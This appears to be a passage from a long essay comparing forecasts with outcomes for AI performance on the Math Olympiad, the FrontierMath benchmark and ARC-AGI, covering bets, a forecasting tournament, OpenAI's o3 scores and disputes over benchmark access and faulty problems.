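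In his Manifold comment, Christiano also explained that his odds came mainly from the worry that a traditional theorem prover would get gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less, by solving geometry, standard types of equations and the two easiest problems. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, unusual combinatorics. He was right about the combinatorics, but language models won gold in a year with a cutoff of 35, the highest of the four years in his window.

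He said he started so low partly because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and partly because Yudkowsky had picked this question as the one they disagreed on most. He thought the main factor was that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, even before the gold medals.

### Five hundred dollars

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a smaller bet from 2023, this one for money. Its author, Kelvin, made the bet on Twitter with Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute. They used conditions similar to those of a Metaculus question, which required a gold-level score on the most recent Olympiad, but again left out the open-source rule. Mowshowitz agreed to decide any dispute.

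Kelvin wanted people to commit to a prediction beforehand because he thought many had no settled opinion and could absorb any result without feeling surprised. He said that if AI didn't come close, he would conclude that searching for good lines of reasoning was much harder in mathematics than in games such as Go, that superintelligence was further away, and that the bottleneck was probably search methods rather than model size. One commenter objected that the winning system would probably have trained on earlier Olympiad problems, and put the chance of a gold by 2026 without such training at 30–35%. Others replied that human contestants practise on the same problems.

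After the 2024 silver medal, Kelvin wrote that he was very likely to win the bet, and the July 2025 results met its terms. Neither side published a probability, so the bet shows only that Kelvin was willing to risk $500 on gold and Vassar was willing to risk money against it.

In the comments, Christiano wrote that the contest mattered because Olympiad problems, though clearly easier than research, are not very far from the work scientists need to do. He thought that, with suitable training data, a thousand to ten thousand times more computation or equally large improvements in methods could close the gap between Olympiad gold and AI that transforms research.

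### The tournament of 2022

Christiano and Yudkowsky both had strong prior opinions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from a much larger group. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in four stages from June to October 2022, with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

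Minerva had been out for four months by then, so the participants had evidence that Christiano and Yudkowsky had lacked, but their forecasts for the Olympiad were no bolder. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters put the probability of gold by 2025 at 2.3% and the domain experts put it at 8.6%. The median superforecaster expected gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

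The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on each of the tournament's four AI benchmarks, with the surprise in bits. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU score | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
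| Olympiad gold | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

The superforecasters' surprise across the four questions adds up to about 15 bits and the experts' to about 9. If the questions were independent, that six-bit gap would mean the experts gave this set of outcomes about 64 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This overstates the difference, because anyone who expected slow progress in language models in 2022 was likely to miss on all four questions, which makes the misses closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

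By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them overall. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

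The Institute found that individual participants did not outperform either of two very simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that then didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, which favored the algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

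A forecaster who had learned from this to extend trends would have had little data to work with for the Olympiad. No AI system had come close to a medal before 2024, so there were no earlier scores to extrapolate from, and the no-change algorithm would have predicted no gold in 2025.

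## December 2024: o3's score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath had no history to extrapolate from either, because the benchmark was six weeks old when OpenAI announced o3's score. The expectations on record are remarks from its launch that didn't include probabilities, so nobody can score them in bits.

### The launch in November

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, including Olympiad problem writers and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. One sample problem is to find a degree-19 polynomial with certain properties. Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although the top models of the time scored above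 90% on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks.

The announcement quoted two Fields medallists. Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, to work with a modern AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said the problems he looked at were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. He said they appeared to be "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems".

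Tao and Gowers were describing only the research-level problems that Besiroglu and colleagues had shown them, which were some of the hardest in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* likewise says that three Fields medallists and an Olympiad expert found the hardest subset exceptionally challenging and expected AI to need several years to solve such problems. A model could therefore solve a quarter of FrontierMath without contradicting these assessments, as long as the problems it solved were easier ones.

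### The announcement of 20 December

OpenAI presented o3 on a livestream. According to the blogger Simon Willison's live notes, the company showed a score of 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, up from 83.3% for o1. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, as saying that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the exact figure on OpenAI's chart was 25.2%.

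The chart also showed a lower score, which drew much less attention. In a comment on the March 2025 essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI had given two very different results for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He did not know what caused the difference, but listed extreme amounts of computation, tools, majority voting and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work) as possibilities. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, assumed that the lower score came from 6 attempts per problem and the higher one from about 1,000, but those are the numbers for o3's ARC-AGI test. OpenAI opened o3 only to safety testers that day.

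Even the lower score may have been several times the previous record. The higher one was more than 12 times the record, and it alarmed people who knew the benchmark well. The essay's author, a former Olympiad silver medallist who worked at the European AI Office, was "really freaked out" and asked Glazer the next day what he thought. Glazer said he was also shocked and now expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold medal.

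Glazer's shock is better evidence than most after-the-fact surprise because he was the benchmark's main developer and knew how hard the problems were meant to be. But he had not published a numerical forecast, and the only record of his shock is someone else's recollection of the conversation.

### Easier problems and educated guesses

FrontierMath's problems vary widely in difficulty, which is one reason to be less surprised by o3's score. In a thread that Second Thoughts summarises, Glazer explained that reviewers rate each problem for background (how much mathematics the solver must know), creativity (how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas) and execution (how many hours the remaining calculation takes). Roughly a quarter of the problems are reportedly about as hard as Olympiad problems. Of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in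 Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3.

Those proportions describe the models that Epoch AI had observed, which may not have included o3. If they held for o3 too, its roughly 45 correct answers out of 180 would include about 18 from Tier 1, 22 from Tier 2 and only 4 or 5 from Tier 3. We could then infer little from its score about its ability to solve the research-level problems that Tao and Gowers had read.

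But easy problems can't explain the jump, because the November models also faced Tier 1 problems and solved less than 2% of the benchmark. Going from almost none of the easier problems to a large share of them in six weeks would still be a big change. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family, solved over 32% of all problems and over 28% of those in Tier 3, which suggests that the harder tiers were not out of reach. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at a lower setting and found a much higher success rate in Tier 1 than in the other two tiers.

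A correct answer may also come from a guess. Besiroglu and colleagues had tried to make the problems "guessproof", so that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of being right. Large numerical answers rule out lucky guesses but not educated ones. If a problem asks for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers, a solver can work out the first few sums (1, 4, 9 and 16), notice that they are squares, and correctly answer 1,000,000 without proving anything. Extending a pattern this way can also give a wrong answer. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 rather than 32 for six.

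Glazer wrote that most of the Tier 3 "solutions" he had seen, and many in Tier 2, came from such shortcuts rather than real understanding. One contributor commented under the March essay that some problems' answers were much easier to guess than others. He had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement when writing his own problems, but another contributor, Daniel Litt, had said he did not fully understand that requirement.

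### What o3-mini wrote while solving the problems

Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 of o3-mini's complete chains of thought on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had run the test at the model's high setting and supplied the texts. Thirteen of the 29 (45%) ended in a correct answer. That share is well above the model's overall score by any count, so the sample is better evidence of how the model worked than of how often it succeeded.

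The mathematicians agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. In about two thirds of the texts, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results, sometimes when the problem's author had deliberately hidden which technique was needed. One mathematician called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner", meaning that it ran quick experiments, noticed patterns and relied on them. In one case, it got the right answer by using a correct conjecture that it did not try to prove. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, but more often than not, the model solved the problem as its author had intended.

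About three quarters of the texts contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas or nonexistent web addresses. Only about 18% of the wrong solutions came very close to being right. The mathematicians complained most about the model's lack of creativity. One said it tried a handful of favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out. Another thought AI might find it harder to solve an Olympiad problem for 13-year-olds, which needs one new idea, than to count the points on a complicated curve, which needs advanced theory and a long calculation.

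Guessing inflated the score somewhat if a correct answer is supposed to show that the model had a proof. Guessing doesn't account for most of o3-mini's correct answers, at least in this sample. Mathematicians also look for patterns in small cases, but they then have to prove that the patterns hold in general, and FrontierMath does not test that step.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public on the day of the o3 announcement, through a one-line acknowledgement in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper. According to The Decoder, an agreement had kept Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the support and had believed that only Epoch AI would use their problems.

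Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could publish results for any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch AI also conceded that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

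One worry is that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. The two organisations verbally agreed that it would not, but outsiders cannot check this. Another is that a developer that can run a benchmark whenever it likes may keep the training methods and settings that raise the score. The score would then overstate how well the model would do on new problems of the same kind, even if the model never saw a solution. The contributor who had commented on guessing thought that OpenAI was probably choosing methods this way, at least indirectly.

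A holdout set could have settled much of this, but Epoch AI had not finished it when OpenAI announced the score. Glazer said he believed OpenAI's report was accurate, but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

Later models have provided better evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has access to all 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but lacks the solutions to 53 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026, solved 42% of those 53 and 52% of the rest. The ten-point gap has a standard error of about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds 20 of the 48 non-public problems from OpenAI entirely, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those 20 and 25% of the other 28. A little earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 50% of the withheld problems and 18% of the others,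 and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting.

These tests are only indirect evidence about o3, because they involve models released a year or more later. But if OpenAI had routinely trained on the solutions, its models should have shown a large gap in the other direction, especially in Tier 4. The chains of thought that Epoch AI studied also look nothing like recall, since they are full of false starts and half-remembered formulas. OpenAI's access seems to have affected the score less than its secrecy damaged trust in it.

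### Why Epoch AI measured 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result for the model, a score of about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that o3 came third, behind o3-mini and the new o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why Epoch AI's results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used better scaffolding or more test-time compute, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

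The change of problems can't explain the whole 15-point gap. If the larger set kept the 180 older problems, and the released o3 solved the same 45 of them but none of the 110 others, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. In that extreme case, the change of problems would account for more than half of the gap, and the rest would have to come from the model and the computing power it used. BusinessGhana reported that the December version used more computing power than the one OpenAI released, and that the 25% was probably an upper bound. Epoch AI's 10% is also close to the lower score on OpenAI's chart.

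The gap is even wider for o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32% on the first attempt using Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from the model. He had read the chains of thought from the high-scoring run and described them as extremely long. In them, the model carried on an internal dialogue, corrected many of its own mistakes and backtracked until it settled on a solution.

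Both sets of numbers can be right. OpenAI reported 25% in December 2024 using an expensive setup that it never fully described, while a customer could get 10% four months later. The 25% is more useful for forecasting the best result of any AI system, provided the forecaster accepts a result that no outsider reproduced, and the 10% is more useful for predicting when mathematicians will have a useful tool.

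### From FrontierMath to an Olympiad gold

People who had expected too little of AI on FrontierMath now expected too much of it elsewhere. Glazer, for example, predicted that o3 would easily win Olympiad gold. The March essay makes this case, and its author says he over-updated too.

He could not use o3 yet, so he tested o3-mini at its high setting, which seemed to score similarly on FrontierMath. As far as he knew, it could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. He also tried it on KöMaL, a monthly contest for Hungarian school students, where it solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the hardest, which are worth six. He judged it about as good as the best eighth-grader in Hungary and worse than he had been in ninth grade.

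One of the problems o3-mini failed, giving the wrong final answer every time, concerns a grasshopper that jumps around on the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. The task is to determine whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved it in the contest. The answer is yes. The grasshopper makes a huge leap to numbers it has never been near, makes the shortest jump it has not yet used, and then leaps back to the smallest number it has not yet visited. If it keeps doing this, and chooses its big leaps so that no length repeats, it lands on every number and uses every jump length. The solution needs almost no knowledge, only the idea of using distant numbers the grasshopper has not yet visited.

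The essay attributes the contrast to FrontierMath's format. FrontierMath problems, like AIME problems, must have answers that a program can check. The author found that the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty is calculating correctly at a pace of 12 minutes per problem. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and knew how hard it is to make such problems creative. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed fewer new ideas than their writers intended.

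Glazer's three ratings help explain why the score misled people. A problem can be hard because of the background it requires, and that kind of difficulty impresses human experts because each of them knows only a few fields well. Gowers, for example, had said that the problems were not in his area. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature doesn't have this trouble. Olympiad problems require only school mathematics but a good deal of creativity. Solving a quarter of the problems on a test that looks harder than the Olympiad therefore doesn't imply that a model could win a gold medal.

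The essay's evidence has weaknesses. The author used the ordinary chat window and gave the model a few tries per problem, while OpenAI's high scores came from much longer reasoning. When Glazer described how well the model used that extra time, the author added a note to his essay calling this an interesting update. o3-mini's failure on the grasshopper problem also doesn't clearly show that it lacked creativity, since the contributor who had commented on guessing called the problem easy and very standard. He took the failure as a sign of how hard it is to predict which problems a model will solve.

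Later results support the essay's main point. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that a version of the Google model scored 29% on FrontierMath in Epoch's testing but reached only bronze level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Other systems won the gold medals in July 2025. Glazer had overestimated o3, but an AI did win gold within seven months of his remark.

The essay also argued that outsiders could not interpret a FrontierMath score. If a new model reached 60%, its author wrote, he would not know whether it was a research-level mathematician or merely a better ninth-grader. He had needed only five minutes to notice that a faulty formula made the first public sample problem nonsensical as stated. The problem had been online for four months, so apparently few mathematicians had read even the samples closely. The problem's author thanked him and corrected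 it, but thought that models had basically interpreted it as he intended.

### The scores since

Models passed 25% in Epoch AI's own testing by October 2025, ten months after OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort, 27% at high effort, and 29% at medium effort with ten times the usual limit on the length of its work. Deep Think also scored 29%. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, averaged 27%, but OpenAI ran that test and Epoch AI only graded it.

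Epoch AI then tried to estimate the most these models could solve of the benchmark. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run produced the right answer. The share solved rose from 29% to 46%, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Counting all runs of all models, 57% of the problems were solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that this would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. It allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

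FrontierMath had far more faulty problems than Besiroglu and colleagues estimated at launch, when they put the error rate at about one problem in twenty. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI then corrected 123 problems and removed 5, together 43% of the original 300. The same share had not been solved by any model by October 2025. The faulty problems are not necessarily the unsolved ones, but errors in the test may explain much of what looked like a limit of the models.

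The errors also mean that the 25% score that shocked people was, if anything, too low. If a third of FrontierMath's problems had no answer that the grader would accept as correct, then o3 solved about 37% of the problems it could have solved.

The table gives scores from Epoch AI's testing. The last two rows use the corrected problems, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
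|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | – |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | – |
| By October 2025 | GPT-5 | 25–29% | – |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
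| Mid-2026 (corrected) | GPT-5.5 | – | about 75% |
| Mid-2026 (corrected) | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |

Tier 4 did not exist when o3 was tested. Scientific American reported that Glazer moved on to it after o4-mini had solved around 20% of the earlier problems. Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Some of the problem writers examined how models had solved their problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved one by Joel Hass, who works on geometry and topology, and then solved a harder version he suggested afterward. Jay Pantone found that the solutions to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently avoided much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's writer did not know about.

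The last two rows come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The rise in Tier 4 from 38% to 88% within a few months overstates the models' progress, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 faulty problems from the tier's original 50. If none of the faulty problems could be solved in their original form, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% means it solved a little over 60% of the sound ones, and these changes account for about half the rise. They account for less if some of the faulty problems could be solved.

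With scores this high, FrontierMath is close to saturation, and Epoch AI has turned to problems that nobody has solved, including the 68 in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record that month on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks.

The expectation from FrontierMath's launch that most clearly failed was about the hardest problems. The experts thought AI would need several years to solve them, and o3's 25% score did not settle whether they were right. Less than two years after the launch, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, solving about 36 of 41 non-public problems. Epoch AI created that tier to be harder than anything in the original benchmark.

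## December 2024: o3's scores on ARC-AGI

On the livestream of 20 December 2024, OpenAI also announced o3's scores on ARC-AGI. Six months earlier, the creator of the puzzles had publicly described a level of performance he doubted language models would reach within a year, so this result is easier to compare with expectations than the FrontierMath result.

### The launch of the ARC Prize

François Chollet designed the test in 2019 to separate intelligence from skill. A machine can become skilled at one task through enormous amounts of practice, but intelligence, in his view, is the ability to learn new skills quickly from very little data. His puzzles therefore require only the "core knowledge" he says people have by age four, such as counting, symmetry and how a ball bounces off a wall.

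On 11 June 2024 Chollet, then a researcher at Google, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes for open-source solutions. ARC Prize (2024) put the record at 34%, up from 20% in the test's early days. The founders wrote that "AGI progress has stalled", defining AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. They argued that scaling up language models would not enable them to learn new skills, and that the field needed new architectures or algorithms that learn while they work on a problem.

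In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a podcast interview published the same day, Patel asked Chollet why the biggest language model in a year's time wouldn't solve the benchmark. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach 80% by then, though he didn't rule it out. He added that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. The contest offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Knoop didn't think anyone would do it in 2024, and he expected the contest to last for years.

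Neither man gave a probability. If "pretty skeptical" meant 10%, an 80% score within the year would bring Chollet 3.3 bits of surprise, and if it meant 20%, 2.3 bits. Traders on a play-money market were considering a lower bar that summer, as its title shows: *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*

Chollet's doubts came from his theory that language models store a huge number of small programs and fetch the one that fits, but cannot put together a new program for a new problem. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine. A model that had learned the general method would handle every shift equally well.

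Patel pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned from a grammar book and a dictionary to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. This is hard to test because nobody can search all of a model's training data for a template. ARC-AGI was supposed to avoid this problem by using puzzles for which no template existed.

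Patel also relayed the view of friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that scale wasn't enough, but thought developers could fairly easily add deliberate reasoning, using the kind of reinforcement learning that later produced reasoning models. Chollet called this step "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months after the interview, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. Patel's friends had described the next advance better than anyone else in the interview, though he reported no probabilities from them.

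### Greenblatt's 50%

The first serious challenge came within days, from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he described how he got an ordinary language model to 50% on the public test puzzles in six days of work.

He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs per puzzle, each a guess at the rule. He ran every program on the example grids and kept those that reproduced all of them. If the rule was to fill the grid with the colour of its one coloured cell, for example, a program that coloured only that cell's row would be discarded. He then chose answers by a vote among the outputs of the remaining programs, and could submit three per puzzle. Showing GPT-4o the output of its most promising programs and asking it to correct them raised the score from 37% to 50%.

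Greenblatt acknowledged that he had used more than 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier entries and had tested only 100 puzzles, which left a standard error of about five points. Doubling the number of programs added about three points, so he estimated that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. ARC Prize later credited him with 43% using 2,048 programs per puzzle.

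He thought his result contradicted Chollet's theory. If the puzzles require at least a little learning on the spot, and choosing the best of several thousand programs isn't learning, then GPT-4o must have learned something when it read the examples. Thousands of random programs would almost never include the right one. Chollet could answer that the choosing is the important part, because it amounts to a search through programs, which he had been recommending. Chollet had already told Patel that letting a language model write and run code was legitimate.

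Unlike Chollet and Knoop, Greenblatt published probabilities:

- He gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would substantially advance performance on ARC-AGI.
- He imagined three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computation and permission to train GPT-4o further. He gave them a 70% chance of beating typical online crowd workers, whose score he guessed at about 70%, for under $100 per puzzle.
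- He gave the same team a 35% chance of reaching 85%.

He expected scale, with suitable tools and prompting, to solve ARC-AGI and many other benchmarks. In early December, two weeks before o3, the benchmark's organisers at ARC Prize described "a massive vibe shift" away from the view, held by most people that summer, that ever larger language models would lead to AGI.

### The test of o3

ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished, "semi-private" puzzles and 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings for the number of attempts.

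| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. OpenAI released a different version of o3, so the preview has no price of its own. In March 2025 ARC Prize used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The odd $167 in the table seems to be left over from the first revision, since it works out to about $600 per million tokens. At that price, the two semi-private runs would have cost about $200 and $34,000 per puzzle. At the o3-pro price, the $167 would be about $22.

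The larger setting used roughly 172 times the computation. On the semi-private puzzles, an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens at either setting, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The share of wrong answers fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. When o1 came out in September, ARC Prize had already noted that accuracy tends to rise by a steady amount each time computation is multiplied by the same factor, so this gain was less surprising than the 75.7% score from only six attempts per puzzle.

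Earlier language models had done far worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," wrote Chollet, according to Willison. But 5% is a low baseline, because Greenblatt had reached 43% with the same GPT-4o by adding computation and a few days of engineering. Measured from 43%, o3 with six attempts gained 33 points rather than 71. That is still a very large gain in half a year, and o3 needed far fewer attempts than Greenblatt's method.

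Chollet's one-year forecast failed after six months. Greenblatt's forecasts look much better. If o3 counts as the next generation, his 80% forecast came true, with a log-score penalty of only 0.32 bits. OpenAI's work also resembles that of the team he imagined, and o3 scored above 70% and just short of 85% on the public puzzles, for less than $100 per puzzle at the newer price. But it isn't clear that o3 was developed from GPT-4o, or that OpenAI stayed within a team of three and $10 million, so nobody can score those two forecasts properly.

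### Chollet's explanation

Chollet immediately accepted the result and called it a genuine breakthrough. In his account, older models could only retrieve and run stored programs, while o3 builds a new program for each puzzle in the form of a chain of thought. He supposed that o3 searches through many possible chains, using a second model to identify promising ones, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game.

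He saw two differences from the kind of search he had recommended in June. A chain of thought is written in ordinary language, so the system can't test it by running it on the examples, as Greenblatt had done with Python programs, and has to rely on another model to evaluate it. The system also depends on chains of thought that people have written, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

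This explanation fits part of what Chollet had said before. In June he had argued that scaling alone would fail and that systems needed to adapt while solving a problem. Greenblatt's figures support him on scaling, since generating two million programs per puzzle is an impractical way to reach 70%. OpenAI got much further with a new kind of training and extensive reasoning at test time. Chollet had also said in June that he would change his mind if he saw a model adapt to truly novel tasks, and he did so when he thought he had seen it.

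The explanation fits less well with how hard Chollet expected the missing step to be. He had called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" and said that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. Within months, OpenAI supplied the missing step by training a language model further. In his December post, Chollet treats o3 as a different kind of system, so he can say that it succeeded where language models failed. Someone who had heard only the June interview would probably have counted o3 as a language model.

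Chollet was guessing that o3 uses search, and he wrote that outsiders could only speculate about how the model works. He took its cost as a sign that it explores an enormous number of paths. But o3 solved three quarters of the puzzles with six attempts each, and a thousand more attempts per puzzle added only 12 points. It could have earned most of its score without any separate search, by writing long chains of thought in which it noticed its mistakes and backtracked, as o3-mini did on FrontierMath.

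### How much the scores prove

Cost was the most obvious objection. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so even o3's cheap setting cost several times as much as a human. Chollet anticipated this and said that prices would fall quickly and that readers should plan for it.

A second objection is that OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" and had not tested an untuned version, so the size of the effect is unknown. But this was very different from what Chollet had called cheating. He had in mind entries like Jack Cole's, which trained a small language model on millions of generated puzzles and then again on each test puzzle as it came up. Chollet had told Patel that some training on the format was fine. The training set exists for that purpose, and its rules are not supposed to recur in the test.

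The contest entries raise more doubt about the benchmark than about o3. Chollet reported that a large ensemble of low-compute entries could now score 81% on the private test puzzles, and that simple trial and error over possible programs could have scored up to 50% years earlier. These entries were not generally intelligent, so narrower methods could evidently solve many of the puzzles. But the 81% came from combining many specialised programs, and o3 did about as well by itself.

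Chollet also stressed that o3 failed on some very easy puzzles. Even with 1,024 attempts, it failed to solve about 9% of the public set, although people find those puzzles straightforward. He took this as a sign that o3 differs fundamentally from human intelligence, and he didn't think it was AGI.

Whether o3 outperformed people depends on the human baseline used. Chollet had told Patel that average humans scored about 85%, but according to Greenblatt that figure came from the easier training puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public test puzzles. By that measure, o3's 82.8% was well above the average worker's score. ARC Prize prefers to point out that 99% of the public test puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each, which measures whether people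 can solve the puzzles at all rather than how well a typical person does.

### The forecast for ARC-AGI-2

In the post praising o3, Chollet also wrote that ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, was nearly ready. He said early tests suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high computation, and that a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

Chollet was probably right about o3, since ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and even the best commercial model was still below 40% that December. But this forecast was easier than the one he had made in June, because he already had early test results and was helping to choose the puzzles, so he could keep ones that current models failed. He did not predict how long the new puzzles would stay hard for AI models.

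The new puzzles remained difficult for the best commercial systems for about a year. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for $30 per puzzle. By March 2026, The Decoder reported, both the old and the new puzzles were effectively saturated, largely because of software that organises a model's work.

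The contest took longer because its entries must be open source and run on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score that year as 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% the next year and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Knoop's guess from June 2024 was about the contest, and it held up well. No one scored above 85% under the contest's rules for two and a half years, although the puzzles had become harder during that time. o3 had passed 85% in six months without having to meet the contest's limits.

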